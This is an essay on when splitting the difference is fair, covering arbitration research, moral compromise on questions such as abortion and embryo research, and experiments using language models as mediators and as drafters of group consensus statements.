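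To get round this, Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, invented 25 pay disputes in which the offers varied independently of the facts. They sent them to practising arbitrators, and 64 returned usable decisions. Each case gave figures for inflation, pay rises elsewhere in the industry, and local and national wages, along with the state of the company's finances. Where awards fell between the offers, Farber and Bazerman found that they fitted a weighted average:

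award = *w* × (what the facts suggest) + (1 − *w*) × (an average of the offers)

If *w* is 0, the arbitrator looks only at the offers, and if it is 1, only at the facts. The arbitrators put more weight on the facts, especially when the offers were far apart.

Suppose *w* is 0.7, the facts suggest 8%, and the offers are 5% and 9%. If the arbitrator counts both offers equally, the award is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7%. If the union asks for 19% instead, the award rises to 9.2%. Asking for 10 more points gains the union 1.5 points, whereas simple halving would have gained it 5. It would gain even less if the arbitrator responded to the wider gap by relying more on the facts.

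Bloom wasn't convinced. About a quarter of the awards in that experiment were exactly equal to one side's offer, which suggested to Bloom that the offers influenced arbitrators even when they contained no information. Bloom therefore used four real disputes over police pay in New Jersey and sent different arbitrators the same facts with different final offers. The results for North Bergen were:

| Employer's offer | Union's offer | Midpoint | Average award | Arbitrators |
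|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.30% | 6 |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.70% | 5 |
| 0% | 14% | 7% | 6.97% | 3 |

When the employer offered nothing and the union asked for 14% instead of 9%, the average award rose by 2.67 points, slightly more than half of the 5-point increase in the demand. These groups are tiny, but the average award also tended to follow the midpoint between offer and demand across all 55 arbitrators in the four disputes. It did so less closely in one town.

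Yet only eight of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint, and almost all the arbitrators cited the facts to justify their awards. Bloom suggests that they considered the facts but disagreed about how much each mattered. Those disagreements would then look like random noise, and only the offers would move the awards in a consistent direction. The arbitrators were also unpaid, and nobody would act on their awards, so they may have taken less care than usual.

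Exaggerating therefore probably helps in wage disputes, but it's unclear how much. Farber and Bazerman found that arbitrators gave less weight to offers that were far apart, while Bloom found no sign of this.

Arbitrators seem to split the difference less often when the question is whether someone broke a contract or a law. *Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013) examined 440 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed in 2008. In cases under employers' standard procedures, only 17 of 196 awards were for more than 20% and up to 80% of the claim. The largest group of claimants got nothing, and the next largest got more than 80%. Partial awards were more common in cases brought by employees who had negotiated their own contracts, but still made up only 26% of those cases.

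Greenbaum (2015), in *Putting the Baby to Rest*, likewise found very few compromises in a random sample of more than 400 commercial arbitration awards. In an earlier survey, however, 70% of responding in-house lawyers believed that arbitrators split the difference. Experiments on international arbitrators, reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, also cast doubt on that belief.

This difference makes sense. Nobody can prove that a police officer's pay should rise by 6% instead of 7%, and the two offers at least indicate what each side might accept. But a worker who was lawfully dismissed has no claim to half the damages.

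### When halving is right

Halving is a good answer when there is only one thing to share, dividing it doesn't reduce its value, both people have an equal claim to it, and they would lose more by bargaining further than they could gain. If two friends bought a bicycle together and sold it for $80, they should take $40 each. Finding out whether one of them needs the money sooner would hardly be worth the trouble.

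Before the sale, they couldn't have halved the bicycle itself, but they could have taken turns riding it, or one could have bought out the other. If one had paid three quarters of the price, their claims wouldn't have been equal.

When claims are unequal, several ways of dividing the money can be reasonable. Suppose a bankrupt shop has $300 left and owes one supplier $100 and another $500. Equal shares would be $150 each, which is more than the shop owes the first supplier. Dividing the money in proportion to the debts gives them $50 and $250. A third rule divides the money equally but gives neither supplier more than it is owed, so they get $100 and $200. *Against the proportionality principle* reports that in questionnaires about such cases, outside observers and people playing arbitrators overwhelmingly choose proportional shares, but people who bargain for themselves sometimes prefer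 one of the other rules. A writer who chooses equal shares should therefore give a reason instead of treating them as the neutral default.

The easiest condition to misjudge is whether bargaining is worth the effort, because people with a fixed-pie bias assume one side can gain only if the other loses, so they see nothing to gain from it. Asking each person what matters most to them takes a minute, and it's usually worth doing before halving anything they will have to live with for long.

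### Language models as mediators

Language models can readily suggest trades when they know what both sides want. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had left each other, and apologies. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some pairs had a mediator built from two versions of GPT-5, some had a human mediator with no special training, and some had no mediator.

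Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and only 14 on keeping its bad review up. Sellers put an average of 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the review removed. Many pairs could therefore make a deal in which the buyer got some money back and took the review down.

The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one, the buyer would either return the jersey, pay the return postage and get a full refund, or keep the jersey and get a partial refund, and both sides would update their reviews. A human mediator, by contrast, told one pair that they would both "have to make some compromises".

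The effect on outcomes was less impressive. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, pairs with the AI mediator tended to score more points in total than pairs with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, and those differences could easily be due to chance. The sellers' messages did become less negative after the AI stepped in, based on another model's emotion scores.

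A good trade may not be enough to settle a dispute if the parties are too angry to finish the deal. In one dispute with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed. That was the biggest issue, but they were still arguing about the reviews and an apology when the seller lost patience and the talks collapsed.

The AI probably benefited from competing against crowdworkers rather than professional mediators, and from a list of both sides' points, which every mediator could see. A chatbot normally has no such list when someone consults it about a quarrel.

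Other recent studies are weaker evidence of whether people will accept a model's proposals. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had models judge how fair and how heated Reddit arguments were, then write messages to calm them down. Models sold through an API did better than open-source ones, but part of the test used simulated users, who may be easier to calm than real ones. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system that simulates whole mediations based on real disputes. Its results fit established sociological theories, but real people might not consent to what simulated people accept.

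### Settling a quarrel between two people

If both flatmates are in the conversation, a chatbot can get much of the information that Hale and Gratch's mediators had. It could ask each of them to divide 100 points between quiet weeknights, late weekends and anything else they care about, preferably without seeing the other's answer. It can then propose two or three packages and let them choose. The points will only be a rough guide. When Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58).

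If the flatmates want a ruling, the chatbot should first check whether they disagree about a fact. Suppose one says the other still owes $200, and the other says they repaid it in March. Like $44 for the restaurant bill, $100 can't be the right answer, and a bank statement might end the argument. If there's no evidence either way, they might still agree on $100 to share the risk of a mistake, but the chatbot should say they're sharing that risk and not imply that the debt is $100.

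If the flatmates disagree about a single amount, such as how much one should pay for a broken speaker, the chatbot could use the final-offer rule. Both would agree in advance that the chatbot will choose the more reasonable of their two offers, which gives them a reason not to exaggerate. The rule would work poorly for the argument about music, because the chatbot couldn't choose the weekday and weekend trade unless one of them had already thought of it.

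Often only one of the flatmates is talking to the chatbot. The early riser might write, "I want the music off at 9 and my flatmate wants to play until 1. What's fair?" Answering "11 p.m." favours the person telling the story, who could have claimed to want silence from 7 and moved the midpoint to 10. The chatbot also has only a second-hand account of the absent flatmate's position and doesn't know the reasons behind it.

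A better reply would be, "Which nights do you most need to sleep early, and do you know why your flatmate plays late? If your flatmate mainly cares about weekends, you could offer later nights on Fridays and Saturdays in return for quiet on weeknights. If you don't know, you could ask before suggesting a time." This gives the user something to do that evening without implying that the flatmate has agreed to anything.

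The same method can help with public questions such as how many refugees to admit, where money for housing might matter more to some opponents than the exact number. But nobody in the conversation can accept terms for their whole side. The method also won't help when people refuse on principle to trade what they are defending.

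## Recognise disputes that people refuse to settle by halves

The flatmates could swap quiet weeknights for late weekends because neither thought the other was asking for something wicked. Many people on each side of the abortion debate do think this of their opponents, and being offered half of what they want can seem worse to them than losing a vote.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined laws that split the difference on a moral question. If the British disagree about abortion, Parliament could make it a crime for women born in even years and leave it legal for women born in odd ones. If Alabamians disagree about racial discrimination, the state could ban it on buses and allow it in restaurants. Crowe quotes both examples in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*. Dworkin called these *checkerboard* laws and thought most people would reject them without being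 sure why.

It's surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with the birth-year law. Suppose 1,000 women want an abortion each year, half of them born in even years. Everyone obeys the law, and opinion is so evenly divided that each side is equally likely to win a vote. Someone who thinks every abortion is wrong can expect 500 wrongs a year under the birth-year law. A winner-takes-all vote gives an even chance of 1,000 wrongs or none, which also averages 500. The numbers are the same for someone who thinks every refusal is wrong. So neither side does worse on average by splitting, and people who dislike gambling on something so serious should prefer the split.

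In *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, Westmoreland (1991) explains that Dworkin accepted much of this. The law would give each half of the country a fair share of influence, and each side would see fewer injustices than if the other side won outright.

Even so, hardly anyone would want it. An opponent who thinks abortion kills a child would have to endorse a law that protects some children and not others because of their mothers' birthdays. A supporter who thinks women have a right to decide would have to accept a law that denies half of them that right. Both might rather lose the vote, since they could then keep arguing for the law they believe in without having endorsed this one.

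Dworkin's explanation was that a state should act on a consistent set of principles, which he called *integrity*. If a state leaves some women free to have an abortion but prosecutes others, it has to justify the freedom with a principle that it must reject to justify the prosecutions. He did allow a divided community to compromise over which scheme of justice to adopt, but not to adopt "a compromised scheme of justice", in a passage quoted by Besson (2003) in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*.

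### Do we need integrity to explain this?

Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, thinks the birth-year law has a simpler fault, which is that it treats women differently by year of birth for no good reason. Many reasonable laws draw arbitrary lines. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, though they're no less wise than someone who turned 18 the day before. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but there's a good reason to have one, and Marmor sees no such reason in the abortion case.

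Sharing can justify treating equally deserving people differently when there isn't enough for everyone. If 200 equally deserving children apply for 100 school places, a lottery is a sensible way to choose. The state faces no such shortage with abortion, because it could permit it to every woman or to none. A defender of the birth-year law could argue that it shares the result between two halves of a divided country, but the law would refuse half of the women only to make the totals come out even.

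Westmoreland objects to counting injustices. If justice meant minimising them, it could require a state to convict an innocent person whenever that prevented several other injustices. Most people who care about justice think each person has claims that the state may not sacrifice to improve the total. On that view, justice already rules out the birth-year law, without any appeal to integrity. Crowe thinks integrity matters, but only as a means to certain basic values that people expect their laws to serve. A law that contradicts itself can't serve those values well.

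Marmor goes further and defends some of the inconsistency that Dworkin disliked. People in a free country hold conflicting moral outlooks, and a perfectly coherent body of law would have to follow just one of them. Legislatures bargain, and new governments leave many of their predecessors' laws in place, partly out of respect for the people who elected those predecessors. This can make the law a patchwork, but Marmor prefers that to letting the winners impose everything they believe.

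I find Marmor's simpler test more useful for someone writing an answer, because it doesn't rule out every proposal that mixes two sides' principles.

For example, the philosopher George Sher suggested keeping abortion legal but not paying for it with public money, and Gutmann and Thompson suggested funding it only with taxes from people who support abortion rights. Both proposals have a justification that a rule based on birthdays lacks, since they spare opponents from funding what they regard as killing. But Sher's would leave some poor women unable to afford an abortion.

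May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, rejects both proposals and argues that disagreement by itself never gives people a reason to accept a policy they think is morally worse. Someone persuaded by an opponent's arguments is correcting a mistake, not compromising. Someone who remains unpersuaded but can't pass anything without the opponent's votes has a practical reason to give way. May accepts that such practical reasons are sometimes a politician's weightiest moral reasons. A writer who proposes a concession on a moral question should therefore say what it would achieve, because the other side's disagreement may not be enough to justify it.

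### Compromise and personal integrity

Martin Benjamin argues in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that people can compromise on a principle without the self-betrayal they often fear. Integrity depends on the whole pattern of a person's commitments, which may include respect for people who reasonably disagree as well as a view on the question at hand. Benjamin describes *circumstances of compromise*, in which the facts are uncertain, the moral question is complex, resources are scarce, and people who have to go on dealing with each other need a decision soon. In those circumstances, accepting terms that seem second best can preserve more of what someone stands for than fighting on or giving in.

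Suppose a doctor wants to keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator, and a nurse thinks this is cruel. They agree to continue for one more week and stop if the patient hasn't improved. Neither has to pretend that a week is the right answer. The doctor has given the patient another chance, the nurse has limited how long the suffering can go on, and they may learn something new during the week. Ventilating the patient on alternate days would also split the difference, but that would defeat both their purposes.

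Besson is less persuaded by the appeal to self-respect. Nobody may have held the halfway position before the bargaining began, and Besson doesn't see how respect for oneself or for an opponent could require adopting it. Accepting the opponent's view entirely, or taking a vote, might show more respect. This is a good objection to alternate days on the ventilator, but it seems weaker against the extra week, because both the doctor and the nurse can see the point of the extra time.

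Some compromises are wrong whatever they achieve. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) thinks peace is often worth having even at the expense of justice, but never if the agreement sets up or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. Margalit calls such an agreement a *rotten compromise*.

One of Margalit's examples is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Foreword Reviews' *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* points out that the agreement didn't even bring peace, since Hitler occupied the rest of the country in March 1939 and invaded Poland six months later. But a rotten compromise would be wrong even if it worked. May takes a similar view of the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery in new territory. Perhaps opponents of slavery couldn't have avoided these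 compromises, but that didn't make them morally acceptable.

Margalit's limit is easiest to apply when people agree about who the victims are. It can't settle the abortion dispute, because someone who regards a fetus as a child thinks it is cruel to permit abortion, and someone who doesn't may think it is cruel to force a woman to give birth.

### Offering money for something sacred

A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material gain. Negotiators might suspect that such people are just holding out for a better price. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

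All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study, but some ruled it out no matter how much their people stood to gain. Ginges and colleagues call this second group *moral absolutists*. They made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return) and about 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the settlers' experiments, the versions were:

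| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| Deal with money | The same, and the US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Deal with a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return, which is sacred to them |

The symbolic concession gave the settlers nothing practical, since Israel wouldn't be taking in refugees under the basic deal either.

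The extra benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. In another experiment, the deal promised settlers a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, instead of money, and this backfired too.

The symbolic concessions generally had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, for example, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly in half. If 40% would have reacted that way to the basic deal, about 26% would do so with a concession added. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so that doesn't explain the drop.

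These results are striking, but the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so are easier to pass. The effects were clearer on anger and support for violence than on acceptance, so people may have been less angry about a deal they would still refuse.

The researchers also interviewed leaders. In 2006, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk" about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state before making a deal. An apology or an acknowledgement may make negotiation possible where an offer of money would have ended it, though neither man promised to accept the terms that followed.

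Later evidence is mixed. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent review, still warns that material incentives could backfire with the most committed fighters, but it comes from the same line of research and isn't an independent replication. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* offers more support for ordinary bargaining. In representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, both groups preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, along with access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people.

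Both findings can be true, because a population can prefer a deal on average while a large minority finds it outrageous. Practical benefits may also be welcome when nobody presents them as an exchange for something sacred. So if a user asks a chatbot how to settle a dispute over a holy site, the chatbot could first ask what each side would need the other to acknowledge. It shouldn't start by suggesting compensation.

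### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Some moral compromises do last. After the birth of the first IVF baby in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, so research that destroyed it was wrong from the first day. Others thought that a tiny cluster of cells had no such right and that research could help people who were infertile or at risk of passing on a disease. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this limit law in 1990.

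Researchers gained legal permission to work and a rule they could follow. Opponents gained a ban on using older embryos, a system of licences, and legal recognition that a human embryo is more than a tissue sample. The rule was a compromise for people who could accept some research under strict limits. But people who believed in a right to life from fertilisation didn't get even half of what they wanted, because researchers would still destroy embryos.

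The committee had reasons for choosing 14 days. At about 14 or 15 days, a faint band of cells called the *primitive streak* appears, marking where the body will form. Until roughly then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people doubt that it is yet one individual. The embryo also has no nervous system at that stage, so it can't feel pain. None of this makes day 13 morally very different from day 15, but inspectors can't enforce a gradual change. Warnock denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily and defended it by saying that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

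The rule probably lasted so long partly because it barely restricted researchers. As Greely (2022) explains in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, for most of its history nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days. Then several groups reached 12 or 13 days, and scientists began to press for a later limit. This fits Follett's warning that people who give something up in a compromise will try to get it back, although for decades researchers couldn't have used what they had given up.

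In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator recommended a new limit of 28 days for human embryo research (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended the same limit (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). In December 2026, a review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. These are only recommendations, and the legal limit in Britain is still 14 days.

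Supporters of a later limit hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying the third and fourth weeks of development, which scientists know little about. Greely proposes basing the limit on when laboratory embryos are most useful. Researchers can rarely obtain embryos from the first four or five weeks through miscarriages or abortions, so they have few ways to study that stage without laboratory embryos.

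The usefulness of the research is a reason for a line at about 28 days, but it's a different kind of reason from the one for 14. Someone who accepted 14 days because an embryo might not yet be an individual has no cause to accept 28 on that ground alone. Neither reason supports 21 days as a fair compromise, because that limit would come after the primitive streak and still close off part of the period that scientists want to study.

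### A middle that people hold for its own sake

Moral questions can have a middle position, as abortion does, even though the birth-year law might suggest otherwise. Polls in the United States have long found that most people think abortion should generally be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, and that far fewer think so for the last three. Many people must therefore want it to be legal early in pregnancy but not late.

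Those answers don't reveal people's reasons, and some may be thinking about which laws could pass. But there are good reasons for the view that don't depend on pleasing both camps. Someone may think that a fetus has a stronger claim to protection as it develops, or that a woman should have enough time to discover a pregnancy and decide. The legal scholar Annette Clark argues for exploring intermediate positions even if neither movement accepts them, because many people believe both that women have a strong interest in making their own reproductive decisions and that human life has value in itself.

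May also argues that a moderate position may be someone's considered view of how to balance two values rather than a compromise, and that a person can hold it just as firmly as others hold theirs. Ronald Dworkin, for example, later defended a view of abortion that gave weight to both women's autonomy and the sanctity of life, and he offered it as the right answer, not as a deal between the two sides.

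A middle position on abortion isn't correct just because it's in the middle, and it won't satisfy people who think abortion is always killing or that the state should never interfere. People who favour time limits also disagree about the number of weeks. But a writer who describes only the two opposing movements leaves out the very large group of people in between.

### Questions to ask about a proposed middle

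Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a middle position on the death penalty. Executing every second murderer would split the difference, and so, in a way, would keeping the penalty only for cases with overwhelming proof of guilt. A few questions bring out the difference:

- **Can someone defend the line without mentioning the disagreement?** A person worried about executing the innocent could defend the stricter standard of proof even if everyone else agreed with them. Nobody would propose every second murderer except to even out the score.
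- **If the exact line is arbitrary, does there have to be a line somewhere?** A limit on embryo research needs a number of days. There's no similar need to sort murderers into odd and even.
- **Does anyone hold the position, and what do the others lose?** Some people do want a stricter standard of proof. Someone who thinks all execution is wrong would still be losing, though perhaps less often, and the answer should admit it.
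- **Would either side see the offer as a bribe?** Telling an opponent of execution how much money it would save treats a moral objection as a matter of cost. It might be better to start by acknowledging what the opponent is trying to protect.
- **Does the proposal ask people to accept cruelty or humiliation as the price of agreement?** If it does, Margalit's limit applies however many people would sign. If the two sides disagree about whether it does, as they may over execution itself, the chatbot should explain that disagreement and not offer a number of executions in between.

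## Have a model draft common ground and let the parties judge it

Both sides might still refuse a proposal that passes all of those tests. The surest way to find out is to show it to them. Mediators have always done this, but writing a statement that several people might accept takes a while, and rewriting it after they object takes longer. A language model can produce a new draft in seconds.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing it with 5,734 people in the UK. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues,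 2022) describes a simpler predecessor.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The participants worked in groups of about five and never spoke to each other. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements that the group might endorse.
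3. A smaller reward model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If one draft beats every other draft head to head, it wins.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
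6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The model writes revised versions in light of the criticisms, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original and the best revision.

The simulated vote in steps 3 and 4 only decides which drafts people get to see. After that, they vote for themselves.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's lead over these amateurs was modest, and neither the machine nor the mediators could revise their statements after criticism.

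Criticism seems to help a lot. In three further rounds of the experiment, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time.

The groups also became less divided on the question itself. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80 − 20) and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first of the three rounds, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

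Being asked twice probably doesn't explain why people's answers converged here, although it can have that effect, as it did in the control groups of some deliberative polls. Another 372 people answered the same kinds of questions before and after reading each other's opinions, with no group statement, and their agreement didn't change. But any good statement might have the same effect, whether a machine or a person wrote it, because opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

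Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The participants had no briefing papers or expert witnesses, so the result is weaker evidence of what informed people would think than a deliberative poll would be.

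### How much the minority counted

A system that looks for broad approval could simply please the majority. To check, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then worked out how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

position of statement = *w* × (minority's position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority's position)

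On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. The weight *w* on the minority's view was also 0.29 in the first statements, and it rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. If the minority is at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the majority is at 80, the first statement would be at 62.6 and the revised one at 58.4. The minority's objections moved the text towards their view, and the groups still tended to prefer the revised statement.

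The positions are approximate, since they correlated only moderately (0.64) with people's own ratings of where they stood. The majority side still did better overall, growing in about 30% of discussions, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority side.

### Why this isn't just an average

By that formula, a group statement looks like an averaged answer with unusual weights. It differs because the people it describes then read it and can reject it, though the text alone might not reveal this difference.

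An example from Bakker and colleagues shows why they might want to. Three people wrote about whether to lower speed limits. Two were broadly happy with the current limits, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The third wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. In the model's draft, "we" think the present limits are appropriate and want stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast, including pollution.

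The third person lost on the main question and got a mention of pollution in return. Nobody had asked for more education, but the model made that up, perhaps sensibly, and attributed it to all three. Each of them would notice this at once, but someone reading the draft in a newspaper couldn't know it.

Even a statement that everyone endorses isn't quite a compromise in the sense of agreed terms. People may agree with a paragraph about speed limits without consenting to any particular limit on their own street.

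### Several statements instead of one

On some questions, a single statement that represented everyone would have to leave out what they care about most. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore have a language model write a small set of statements, so that each sizeable group has one that represents it.

Suppose 100 people give their views on abortion and the model is allowed to write five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. If 60 people want abortion to be broadly legal, 20 want it to be mostly illegal, and 20 want it to be legal early in pregnancy but not late, a fair set would have three statements for the first group and one for each of the others.

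Suppose the model writes three statements in favour of legal abortion and two against, and nothing about time limits. The 20 people who want a time limit have to be matched with the second statement against abortion. On a scale from 0 to 6, they each give it 1 for how well it captures their view, but they would all have given 5 to a statement about time limits. Fish and colleagues' guarantee rules this out, because if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them must already have a statement they rate that highly.

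The method works in rounds:

1. The model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that 20 people like it a lot.
2. The 20 people who like it most are matched with it and leave the pool.
3. The model writes the next statement for the 80 who remain, and so on.

Fish and colleagues prove that this always meets the guarantee, provided the model predicts ratings perfectly and finds the best statement each time.

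The guarantee is limited because it requires only one of the 20 people to be satisfied and doesn't cover a group of 19. In the real trial, about eight of 100 Americans preferred a statement that would allow abortion in the first three months and restrict it afterwards. None of the five final statements clearly represented them, although three were nearly identical and favoured legal abortion. The guarantee would have covered a group of eight if there had been 13 statements.

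Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". That's impressive, though the researchers chose the matching that gave the highest average rating. Asking the language model GPT-4o to write five statements from the same survey responses did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories. The main advantage of the more elaborate method may be that people can check its result against a definite standard.

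A later paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), also addresses how much space each view receives. If 90 people hold one opinion and 10 hold the opposite, one statement for each would cover everybody but make the two camps look the same size. The paper's stronger guarantee gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

### Do people agree because the statement is vague?

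People who want 20,000 refugees and people who want 100,000 would probably both approve of the statement "We want a fair and well-managed refugee system", but they would remain as far apart as before. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Its example is "the wage should be fair", which may have high support but deserves a low quality score.

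Fish and colleagues show how a reasonable-looking rule can favour vagueness. Suppose there are two people and room for two statements, and they would rate the possible statements like this:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for person 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Written for person 2 | 0 | 3 |
| First vague statement | 2 | 2 |
| Second vague statement | 2 | 2 |

Some older rules for choosing a committee add up each person's ratings of everything selected. Under these rules, the two vague statements beat the two specific ones, because each person's ratings total 4 (2 + 2) instead of 3 (3 + 0). Fish and colleagues count only each person's rating of the one statement that represents them, so the specific pair wins by 3 to 2.

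But their instructions to the model also tell it to leave out anything a group's members fundamentally disagree about. One of the five abortion statements would allow abortion if the mother's life is in danger, or early in pregnancy after rape or incest, and calls for better education. It takes no position on whether other abortions should be legal, so someone who would ban all of those and someone who would permit many could both accept it.

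The survey's wording gave people some reason to object. They rated how well each statement captured their full opinion, and the survey described an ideal summary as concrete. The Habermas Machine's participants rated whether they personally agreed with a statement, and a vague statement can pass that test more easily.

Tessler and colleagues have some evidence that the model's statements weren't empty. A separate group of 155 people judged them clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. The model's statements were also longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The same 155 judges saw no difference between the two kinds of statement in whether they included the minority's view.

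### Do people agree because it's well written?

Clear writing could explain part of the machine's lead over human mediators. Two other experiments better separate the style of a statement from its content.

Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two people's opinions when generating some statements. The people left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the model was responding to what people had written. The difference is fairly small, though, which suggests much of a statement's appeal didn't depend on including a particular person's opinion. Bakker and colleagues admit they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements.

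In the other experiment, 245 people wrote criticisms and then compared new statements. The machine had used their criticisms to write some of the statements but not others, and people preferred the ones that used the criticisms. The same system wrote both kinds, and people had written their criticisms before seeing either, so neither better prose nor the effort of criticising is likely to explain the preference.

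This is good evidence that the revisions dealt with real objections, but not that people had settled the original question. After the discussions, more than 60% of groups in the first of the three main rounds still had members on both sides. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because they think it fairly reports a disagreement.

Another check is to ask each person what the statement would mean in practice. If both sides of the refugee debate endorse a paragraph, they can separately write down how many refugees they think it permits. Answers of 20,000 and 100,000 would show that the statement had hidden the dispute, while answers of 40,000 and 50,000 would show that it had captured some real agreement.

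### What critics say

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticizes the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose three people in a group of five rank draft A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But everyone ranked B first or second, so B has a better claim to be common ground. The paper proposes rules that guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they dislike most.

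The extra weight that revised statements gave to minorities is a partial answer, but it's an average across many groups and doesn't guarantee anything for a particular group. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could replace the voting rule with one that amplifies minority voices. They also explain an advantage of rankings over the 2022 system's averages of predicted scores, which could reward people for exaggerating how strongly they felt.

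Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that a machine built to maximise it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. That seems right in principle, but training a model to win endorsement doesn't encourage such statements unless people prefer them.

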